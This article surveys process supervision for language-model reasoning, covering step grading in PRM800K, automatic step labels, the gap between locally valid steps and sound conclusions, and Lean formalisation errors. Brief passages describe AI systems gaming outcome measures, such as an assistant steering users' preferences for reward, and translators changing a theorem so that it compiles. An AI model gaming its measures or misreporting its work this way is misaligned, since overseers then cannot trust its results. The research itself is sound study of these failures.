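# Locally valid reasoning steps that add up to unsound conclusions

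## What grading a chain step by step means

Process supervision is a way of training or selecting an AI system by grading the individual steps of its written reasoning. It applies mainly to language models, which solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A chain is the sequence of steps together with the answer or conclusion it ends in, and the grader is the person or model that judges it. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, grades only the final answer. Supporters of process supervision hope to catch bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. They have more trouble with a chain whose steps all pass inspection but whose conclusion is wrong.

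For example, a student solving √(x + 6) = x squares both sides and gets x + 6 = x². Moving everything to one side gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 3 or x = −2. The student reports both as solutions, but −2 fails because √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2.

Each line of the algebra follows from the one before, because any number that satisfies one line also satisfies the next. Together the lines prove that any solution must be 3 or −2. They do not prove that both numbers are solutions, since squaring is not reversible (a² = b² does not imply a = b). *Solving equations*, a university teaching note, gives a starker example. Squaring both sides of x + 1 = x leads by correct algebra to x = −1/2, although the original equation has no solution. The note's remedy is to check the candidates after the algebra, which in the square-root problem means substituting 3 and −2 into the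 original equation.

A demanding grader could object to the solver's last line, since "the solutions are 3 and −2" claims more than the algebra supports. But a grader who checks each line of algebra and sees that the solver copied the answer correctly from the final equation may well accept it. To separate these verdicts, we can call a step locally valid if it follows from the question, the given evidence and the earlier steps. A conclusion is sound if the whole chain establishes it from true premises and it answers the question asked.

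### How labellers graded steps in PRM800K

The best-known collection of human step grades is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers graded the steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. The training set contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

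Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, and the paper describes the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and every other step is negative. A misleading but true step is therefore neutral under the main text's description, but under the appendix's, a labeller has to either accept it as reasonable or mark it negative.

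When Lightman and colleagues used the labels to score whole solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive. This barely affected their results (78.2% of problems solved, against 77.4% with neutral steps counted as negative), but the resulting score doesn't distinguish a step that advances the solution from one that is merely correct. Labellers had already seen this difference, because some early chains went through long runs of acceptable steps without making progress.

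Under the written instructions, labellers also had to check more than whether each line was true. To earn the best grade, a step had to be something a smart person might try, even if it later led nowhere, and a labeller had to be able to verify it in about half a minute. Labellers were to mark the final answer line wrong if the solution before it was incomplete. The last step's grade therefore also depended on whether the whole chain was complete, and the square-root chain should fail under that rule.

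In the main phase of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons. One concerns the comparison with outcome supervision. For a correct solution both methods then carry the same information, that everything is in order. For an incorrect one both reveal that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds only its location. Labels beyond the first error would have given process supervision a larger advantage in information. The other reason is cost. Where no easy check of the answer exists, they argue, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to the same work as finding its first mistake. That equivalence holds only if a solution without a mistaken step is a correct solution, which is precisely what the square-root chain puts in doubt. (What to do with the steps after a first error is a separate matter.)

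### Grading steps compared with grading answers

A year earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned by imitating worked human solutions, which counts as process supervision because every step serves as a target. Another learned by trial and error from final answers alone. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively.

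Their reasoning differed more. Human annotators read chains that had reached the correct answer and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitator's and 19.8% of the other model's. These figures are noisy. The second is 7.9% if both raters had to see the error and 31.7% if only one did. In one of these chains, the problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model wrote that there are two days in a day, but it still multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, and correctly answered 12.

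Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score another model's output. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to score the steps of a chain. Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers think this is probably because recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. They warn that the result may hold only in fields like mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

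Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The PRM's selection had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, ahead of both the outcome reward model and a majority vote among the solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. Because the two models were trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller, better controlled experiment. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, and step labels again gave better results. They attributed the earlier tie at DeepMind mostly to the small number of step labels used there.

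The percentages are the share of selected solutions whose final answer passed an automatic check, so a chain that reached the right answer by luck counted as a success. The result is good evidence that step grades help find correct answers in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how many of the selected chains were sound.

Since then, researchers have added automatic and mixed labelling to human annotation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes these methods as easier to scale but less faithful. Newer graders write out an analysis before they judge a step, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one from outcome labels alone. The well-known successes in training reasoning models themselves, however, have relied on outcome rewards, according to *Attention as a Compass* (2025).

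### Why grade steps at all

If outcome rewards work so well, the extra labour of grading steps needs a justification. The fullest early one is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. They first argue that there is no outcome to grade, or none that arrives in time, for many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades, making policy decisions and doing theoretical research. People nevertheless trust some untested results because they understand how the parts fit together. For example, nobody had watched a series of similar telescopes unfold, but engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood.

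The second argument is about safety. Any outcome measure is a proxy for what people want, and a capable system under pressure to score well may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the task. A system that earns approval for each piece of reasoning has no outcome measure to game. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly. If its reward is their total satisfaction, it gains by steering them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead evaluate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it.

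OpenAI made a related argument when it published the PRM800K results in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). It said the main benefit of process supervision is that the model learns to produce reasoning that people endorse and can follow, whereas outcome supervision may reward a process nobody would approve. Safer methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. Process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, so OpenAI described a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and said it did not know how far the finding would apply to other fields.

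None of these authors claims that step grading suits every task. Uesato and colleagues prefer outcome feedback when the outcome can be measured reliably and completely. For instance, a computer chip's power consumption and area are easy to measure, but judging each decision in its layout takes an expert. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single metric, so there is always a temptation to abandon meaningful steps.

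The case depends on solving what Ought calls the fundamental problem, which is reducing a long task to short ones that make sense independently. Its sketch of a literature review includes clarifying the question, asking whether each study addresses it, and synthesising what remains. Judgements about relevance and about the whole are therefore steps too, so process supervision as Ought conceived it covers more than checking each line for errors. Uesato and colleagues also note that innocuous-looking decisions may have large effects in aggregate. They are describing the difficulty of detecting tampering from its results, but this is nearly as much of a problem for a grader who approves decisions one at a time.

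### Correct steps and promising steps

Calling a step good may mean that it is correct, or that it is promising, meaning that continuations from it often reach the right answer. A step can easily be one without the other, and much of the research on automatic labels measures promise but describes it as correctness.

The standard estimate of promise uses random sampling, hence the name Monte Carlo. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe it as follows. Take the prefix, that is, the question together with all steps up to step t. Let a model finish the chain from there many times, and compare each final answer with the known one. The estimate is

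c(t) = (correct continuations from step t) / (all continuations from step t).

Suppose a model continues the square-root chain eight times from the line "x = 3 or x = −2". In six continuations it tests both candidates and reports 3, and in two it reports both numbers, so c(t) = 6/8 = 0.75. Another solver might begin by raising both sides to the fourth power, which gives (x + 6)² = x⁴. This equation is messier, and perhaps only one continuation in eight reaches the right answer, so c(t) = 0.125. Both steps are valid, but c(t) is six times as high for the first. An incorrect step can also have a high value if the model's continuations tend to correct the error.

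Luo and colleagues turn such estimates into labels by treating a prefix as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. They then use binary search to find the first error, meaning the earliest step that is false or does not follow. If some continuation from the midpoint of a faulty chain succeeds, they search the second half, and otherwise the first. In their illustration, the estimate is 0.25 after step four, 0.5 after step six and 0 after step seven, so they mark step seven as the first error. With eight continuations per position, a 16-step chain needs roughly 32 samples instead of 128. They produced over 1.5 million labels this way without human annotation.

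The procedure makes the strong assumption that there are no false positives or negatives. A capable model may reach the right answer from a prefix that contains an error, and a weak one may fail every time from a correct prefix that is hard to finish. The number therefore depends on the model as well as the prefix. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can still be worse than those from humans or from language models asked to judge directly, which is perhaps unsurprising given these errors.

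Human labels also mix the two meanings. DeepMind's annotators looked for the first major mistake, defined as a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. PRM800K's appendix requires progress, which is a milder test of promise.

### What a grader may be shown

A grader's verdict also depends on what it is shown, which at minimum is the step alone. Given only "(x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 3 or x = −2", a grader can confirm the inference but cannot tell whether the equation came from the problem.

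A grader who sees the prefix can check that as well. A PRM normally sees the prefix. In the definition that Luo and colleagues use, it scores a step given the question and the steps before it. At the last step it sees the entire chain, but it has already graded the earlier steps without knowing how the solver would use them.

A grader who sees the full chain can judge a step in light of how it is used later, and can notice that the chain never tests the two candidates. The widest of the four views adds a reference answer. A grader who knows that the answer is 3 has a strong hint that something went wrong in the square-root chain, even if every line looks fine. The PRM800K labellers had the correct final answers but no reference solutions, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them toward one route. The DeepMind annotators had a complete reference solution. Both groups therefore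 had help that the resulting PRMs would lack when scoring new problems.

A grader can see a whole chain of reasoning but be asked to judge only its individual steps. *NeuReasoner* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a grading model the problem and the full chain but tells it to judge only "local validity". The model must flag false calculations, steps that do not follow and arbitrarily dropped cases, and must ignore circular reasoning, which a different check handles. Other methods have the grader give a single verdict on the complete chain. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes these methods as a strong baseline in many mathematical settings, especially when the aim is to decide whether a full solution is acceptable.

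Many complaints about step-by-step grading are about judging steps in isolation, not about how small the steps are. Isolated grading means judging a step without seeing the later steps or the final answer, and without being asked separately about the whole chain. A grader can judge very small steps and still see the rest of the chain, know the final answer and be asked about the whole.

### The objection

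*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) makes the objection exact with two definitions. It calls a chain locally sound if the evidence and the preceding steps support every substantive step, which is also what "locally valid" means here. It calls a response globally sufficient if it meets two further conditions: alignment, meaning that the chain addresses the question asked, and closure, meaning that the chain's claims, taken as premises, establish the submitted answer. A locally sound response that fails either condition falls into what the paper calls the local–global gap. The square-root chain meets alignment but not closure, because its claims don't settle whether −2 is a solution.

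So the objection is this: a grader can judge every step correctly, approve every step, and still have no warrant for the conclusion. The usual worry about graders, that they overlook mistakes, is a different one, and better graders would ease it. A more accurate check of the same local property would do nothing for the square-root chain. The objection names five ways for a chain to go wrong:

1. The steps are valid but follow a poor strategy, or they answer a different question from the one asked.
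2. The chain treats some cases correctly and leaves out another that the conclusion also covers.
3. The conclusion depends on an assumption that no step states, so no step offers it for inspection.
4. Every statement is true, but the selection and order of the statements lead a reader to a false belief.
5. An early step is wrong, and a later accident, such as a second error that cancels the first, brings the chain back to the right answer.

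Unlike the rest, a lucky repair of this last kind involves a chain with a bad step, and a grader who checks correctness should stop there. A grader who goes by the final answer will miss the error, and one who goes by a step's promise often will too, because the right answer could still be reached from the faulty step.

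## When checking every step does certify the conclusion

Mathematicians routinely accept a theorem because careful readers have checked its proof line by line. They are right to, because a complete proof meets conditions that most written reasoning does not. Logicians call the result that checking every step under these conditions certifies the conclusion a soundness theorem, and the argument for it is short.

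Think of a chain as a list of numbered lines. Each line is a premise, a temporary assumption such as "suppose n is odd", or a claim that cites other lines. An assumption is in force from the line that introduces it until a later line discharges it by moving it into an "if", as in "if n is odd, then n² is odd". A line reached under an assumption is available only while that assumption is in force, except to the step that discharges it. Checking every step then certifies the conclusion under six conditions:

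1. The premises are true.
2. Each line follows from the lines it cites and the assumptions then in force.
3. Every term keeps one meaning throughout.
4. The chain discharges all its temporary assumptions, and wherever it splits into cases, the cases cover every possibility.
5. No line depends on itself, either directly or through other lines.
6. The last line answers the question.

Since no line depends on itself, we can order the lines of the chain so that each comes after everything it cites. We then prove by induction that each line is true in every situation where the assumptions in force at that line are true. We suppose that this holds for all the lines before a given line. If the given line is a premise, it is true, and if it is an assumption, it is true wherever that assumption holds.

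Otherwise the line cites earlier ones. An ordinary step cites lines whose assumptions are still in force, so those lines are true in any situation where the assumptions hold. The new line follows from them and its terms have not changed meaning, so it is true there too. Another kind of step discharges an assumption A and concludes "if A, then B". That conditional could be false only where A is true and B is false, which the derivation of B under A rules out. A step that closes a case split is similar, because every situation falls under at least one case and the chain reached the same result in each. Every line is therefore true wherever its assumptions hold. No assumptions remain in force at the last line, so it is true, and it answers the question.

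"Follows" here means that the new line cannot be false if the cited lines are true. A step that is only probably right does not count as part of the proof.

Dropping any one condition lets a false or irrelevant conclusion through:

| Condition dropped | Faulty chain | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True premises | Every prime is odd, and 2 is prime, so 2 is odd. | A valid inference carries a false premise into the conclusion. |
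| Each line follows | n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4. | This is an ordinary error, since n could be 6. |
| One meaning per term | m is even, so m = 2k. n is even, so n = 2k. So m + n = 4k. | The letter k stands for two different numbers. The sum of 2 and 4 is not a multiple of 4. |
| Discharged assumptions | Suppose n is odd. Then n² is odd. So every square is odd. | The conclusion still depends on the assumption. |
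| Exhaustive cases | Positive numbers have positive squares, and so do negative numbers, so all numbers do. | Zero is missing. |
| No self-dependence | The letter is genuine because the witness vouches for it, and the witness is reliable because the genuine letter describes her as honest. | Each claim supports the other, and nothing supports the pair. |
| Answering the question | Asked for the largest prime below 30, a solver proves that 23 is prime. | The conclusion is true, but the answer is 29. |

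The chain about even numbers is the hardest of these to fault line by line. The step "n is even, so n = 2k" is valid by itself, and so is the addition at the end. But an earlier line has already used k for something else, which a grader can discover only by looking back.

### The scope of an assumption

Natural deduction, a family of formal systems that logicians designed to resemble ordinary proofs, has an even plainer example:

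1. n is odd. (assumption)
2. n² is odd. (from line 1)
3. If n is odd, then n² is odd. (from lines 1 and 2, discharging line 1)
4. n² is odd. (from line 2)

Line 4 repeats line 2 word for word, but the step is a mistake. The proof establishes line 2 only under the assumption that n is odd, and line 3 ends that assumption, so at line 4 n could be 4. A grader who saw only lines 2 and 4 would approve the step, because a sentence follows from itself and the rule being broken depends on where the two lines are in the proof.

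The usual rule for generalising works the same way. A proof that shows something about an arbitrary number c may conclude that it holds for every number only if no assumption still in force mentions c. The line that draws this conclusion can look the same whether or not the proof has met this requirement.

One remedy for scope errors is to write each line's assumptions on the line itself. Line 2 then reads "n is odd ⊢ n² is odd", where ⊢ separates the assumptions from the claim. Logicians call such a line a sequent. Line 4 would read "⊢ n² is odd", and a grader comparing the two could see that the assumption that n is odd is missing. So whether a fault is local depends partly on how much is written on each line.

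### Proofs that go in circles

Banning self-dependence seems equally easy, since each line of a proof can be restricted to citing earlier lines. But logicians have also developed sound proofs that contain loops. According to *Circular Induction* (2026), the foundational work is *Sequent calculi for induction and infinite descent* by James Brotherston and Alex Simpson (2011). They present two formal systems for reasoning about inductively defined objects, such as the natural numbers, which are 0 and everything reachable from it by repeatedly adding 1.

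One system has an explicit rule of induction. The other only lets a proof split a natural number into two cases, zero or one more than a smaller number, but allows the proof to continue forever. An infinite proof that keeps repeating itself can be represented as a finite graph with links back to earlier points, which is called a cyclic proof.

Two small examples show how such proofs can succeed or fail. In the first, we want to prove that no natural number x is negative. If x is 0, the claim is true. Otherwise x = y + 1 for some natural number y. Applying the original claim to y shows that y is not negative, so y + 1 is not negative either.

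In the second, the claim to be proved is that every natural number x is negative. If x is a natural number, so is x + 1. Then x + 1 is negative, by the same claim applied to x + 1. Any number smaller than a negative number is negative, so x is negative.

Both proofs use the claim being proved, and every inference in both is correct, yet the first conclusion is true of every natural number and the second is false of every one. The first proof relies on the claim for the previous number, while the second relies on the claim for the next number. If the first claim failed for 5, then since the inferences are correct, it would also have to fail for 4, then for 3, and so on down to 0, where the proof establishes it directly. If the second claim fails for 5, it must also fail for 6, then for 7, and so on without end. This never leads to a contradiction, so the second proof doesn't rule out the claim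 failing for every number.

The good proof is sound because of infinite descent, which Fermat was the first to describe rigorously, according to *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026). Cyclic systems build infinite descent into a requirement called the global trace condition. A trace follows a quantity along a path through the proof, and it progresses whenever a case split replaces that quantity with a smaller one. As *Classical System of Martin-Lof's Inductive Definitions is not Equivalent to Cyclic Proofs* (2017) defines it, the condition requires every infinite path to have, from some point on, a trace that progresses infinitely often. A false conclusion would then produce an endless sequence of ever smaller values, which contradicts the inductive definition, as *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs* (2026) explains.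 Without the condition, any invalid claim can be derived by a graph made entirely of correct inferences.

A checker also has to consider all the ways of combining the loops, because each loop can meet the condition on its own while a combination fails it. Suppose a proof has two loops that share a starting point. One lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, and the other does the reverse. Repeating either loop alone makes one of the numbers shrink forever, as the condition requires. But a path that alternates between them returns to the same values after every two turns and can continue indefinitely. *Circular Induction* notes that deciding the trace condition is PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. Verifying the individual inferences takes little computation by comparison.

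Reasoning written in ordinary prose rarely comes with a graph, but it often includes the step "the same argument applies to the remaining case." Before approving that step, a grader should check that the remaining case is smaller by some measure that cannot keep decreasing forever.

### Making the global condition a step

A defender of step grading can reasonably reply that the faulty chains leave out a step. If a conclusion depends on the cases being exhaustive, the solver should have to write "these are all the cases, so the claim holds", and the grader should judge that line in light of the whole chain. The argument about squares would then need the line "every number is positive or negative", which is false, so the global fault would become an error in a single step.

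Formal logic already works this way. To argue by cases in natural deduction, a proof must cite an established line of the form "A or B". The square-root chain from the previous section would need the closing line "both 3 and −2 satisfy the original equation", and substitution refutes it. A proof that loops back to its own claim can often be rewritten to show that the claim holds for 0, show that it passes from each number to the next, and finish with an explicit step of induction. The proof that all natural numbers are negative cannot take this form, because it would have to start by showing that 0 is negative.

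Even within logic, this translation is not always possible. *Classical System of Martin-Lof's Inductive Definitions is not Equivalent to Cyclic Proofs* gives a cyclic proof of a statement called 2-Hydra, which the corresponding system with explicit induction cannot prove. But the arguments people usually write can normally be given an explicit induction step.

The reply also changes what the grader has to do. A closing line may be only ten words long, but to judge it the grader may have to reread the problem, work out the possibilities and compare them with everything the solver covered. The grader can then no longer judge each step in isolation, even though the steps remain small. The line doesn't help if the grader merely recognises "this covers all cases" as a normal way to end a proof. Under the PRM800K instructions, labellers had to reject a final answer that followed an incomplete solution.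 This is close to having a closing step, but the solver did not have to state that the solution was complete.

The method works best when the problem determines all the possible cases. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so a proof that covers those three cases covers every whole number. The legal moves in a chess position and the possible values of three yes-or-no variables can also be listed in full. In each example, a grader can derive the complete list instead of trusting the solver's.

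Empirical arguments rarely include a list of possibilities that is known to be complete. Suppose an engineer finds that neither the disk, the network nor the power supply caused a server to fail, and concludes that the software did. That conclusion needs the premise "nothing else could have caused it", which a grader can't establish by rereading the argument. A strict grader must therefore reject the premise, and almost every other diagnosis for the same reason. If the engineer instead writes "these are all the causes on our maintenance checklist", the grader can confirm it, but the conclusion about the software no longer follows.

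Plans have the same difficulty. The van, the permit and the crew may all be ready for Friday, but no one can list everything that could delay a move. Asking for a closing line is still useful because it gives the grader an explicit assumption to question, for example by asking whether anyone checked the lift. After such questions, the grader still has to judge how likely an unlisted problem is, and the induction proof doesn't help with that.

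### What a proof assistant leaves unchecked

The reply applies most fully to proof assistants, programs in which a user writes mathematics in a formal language and a computer checks every inference. The one AI researchers use most is Lean. Its small core program, the kernel, rejects a proof that uses an assumption outside its scope or skips a case. Lean also requires a proof by recursion to establish that the recursion ends. The computer thus checks most of the six conditions, but it cannot check whether the axioms are acceptable or whether the formal statement being proved means what its author intended.

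*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows that a small change in translation can change a theorem's meaning. It starts with the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and contains its boundary points. A faithful translation also has to say that the set is not empty, since a function on the empty set has no maximum. One plausible Lean version omits this condition and is false. Another replaces "there is an x such that for every y" with "for every y there is an x". This version says only that each value of the function is no greater than some value, which is trivially true because every value is no greater than itself. Lean would accept a correct proof of this trivial statement as readily as a proof of the real theorem.

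Lean creates further traps because its functions return a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note that dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test automated provers. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these warnings, they had a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a set of assumptions that nothing could satisfy. Many versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates.

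Such defects distort test scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Conversely, a translation weaker than the original is easier to prove. They cite Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle resolved it in 2025, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

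Added axioms are the other gap. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and most Lean mathematics relies on just three standard ones. But a file can add more, and if one of them is the theorem itself, a one-line proof can cite it. Of the 398 proven defects, 199 involved axioms of this sort, all in a single collection. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets a user postpone a proof and still use the unproven statement later. Readers can have Lean print the axioms behind any theorem, and a newer tool called comparator accepts only proofs that use a conservative set of axioms.

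A proof checker can wrongly report that a proof has passed. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success for proofs that had not gone through the normal kernel check. At least three claimed proofs from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### How often translations go wrong

When language models translate statements into Lean, the usual test is whether the result compiles, meaning Lean accepts it as well formed. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much this test misses. They had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. On a random sample of translations by another system, this criterion agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

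The strongest of the eight systems, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and revise its work after error messages. It produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% met the criterion. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the criterion, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. One was a translation of the statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the formal assumptions, so the translated theorem is false.

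Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages, and no other tool, raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that compiled and met the criterion rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed it also rose, from 9 to 76. A system that revises a translation until it compiles will sometimes get it to compile by changing the theorem.

Newer models appear to make far fewer of these mistakes. In one attempt and without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations. A further review by Claude Opus 5.5 and another model found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. However, this review had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human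 labels, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The error rate of current models is therefore uncertain, but the figures for GPT-5.2 are probably a poor guide to it, as is the pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap*, which found some change of meaning in 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis.

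Even when a Lean statement matches the original theorem, the Lean proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a flawed proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

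A similar pattern appeared in the evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that the translation had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In a dozen cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not accept the line as written, so the software corrected it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. This is a problem for grading because the translation is least reliable on the steps that contain errors.

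The most prominent dispute concerns OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI released the proof in September 2026 with a formal version in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different method to reach a different bound on a pressure term. The researchers argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but does not certify the paper's own lemmas and arguments. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

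They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This claim is about arbitrary mathematical texts and implies little about how often a good translator fails on a normal one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, whereas OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, had included one for each of its ten results.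 Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42% figure in late November. OpenAI calls the 722 manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalised results may contain errors.

The first withdrawals came a day after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The two dependent papers show why the truth of the premises needs a separate check. Their inferences could all have been valid, and a reader who accepted the construction might have found nothing to correct.

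That left 719 manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit uncovered the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. For those with Lean proofs, readers still need to confirm that each formal statement matches the result announced in the manuscript.

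OpenAI handled its next three results, announced on 26 October, differently. One is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the 1,147-page proof remains unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Another is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. OpenAI released that proof with a Lean version, and Inc. Russia names three specialists who will examine it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are well placed to judge whether the Lean statement expresses what they meant.

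## Valid steps on the wrong route or toward the wrong question

A solver can take only valid steps and still not answer the question, either because the method is too weak to settle it or because the steps settle a different question. A grader who checks the reasoning line by line can accept such reasoning, just as Lean will accept a correct proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

Suppose a solver has to decide whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which adds 1/k² for every whole number k from 1 up, is below 1.7. The solver can't add infinitely many terms one by one, so he replaces them with slightly larger terms that are easy to add. For every k from 2 up, 1/k² is less than 1/(k(k − 1)), which equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. When he adds these differences, all the pieces cancel except the first:

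(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1.

Together with the first term, which he left unchanged, this shows that the sum is below 2. Every step is valid, but a number below 2 can be above or below 1.7, so the question is still unanswered.

The same replacement works if he starts it at the fourth term. The replacements then add up to 1/3, so the sum is below 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/3, or about 1.694, which is low enough to settle the question.

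The sum is π²/6, about 1.645, so the solver can overestimate it by at most about 0.0551. Replacing 1/k² adds 1/(k²(k − 1)), which is 0.25 for the second term and about 0.0556 for the third. Either replacement alone exceeds this limit, while all the later ones together add only about 0.0495. But the solver would already need to know the sum to do this calculation in advance.

### Why a poor choice of method is hard to fault

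When the solver writes "replace every term after the first", a grader sees a true inequality and a standard technique. If the question had been whether the sum is below 2.1, this would have been the quickest way to answer it. To object, the grader has to work out where the replacement leads, which can amount to solving the whole problem when the problem is hard.

It also isn't obvious that the grader should object to the poor choice. A solver who gets "below 2", sees that this is inconclusive and starts again at the fourth term has lost only a few lines. If he concludes that the sum is not below 1.7, he has made an ordinary error that a careful grader can catch. The choice does harm when he never recovers from it and the chain ends with a guess or no answer.

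Lightman and colleagues give a harder example from the MATH collection, which is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The answer is −√3, and the solution applies several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious. Their model succeeded in about one attempt in a thousand, and they attribute most failures to difficulty choosing which identities will help. All the standard identities are true, so checking that the model applied one correctly doesn't help with that choice. Their PRM did recognise a successful solution when the model found one, but they picked this example to show the PRM at its best.

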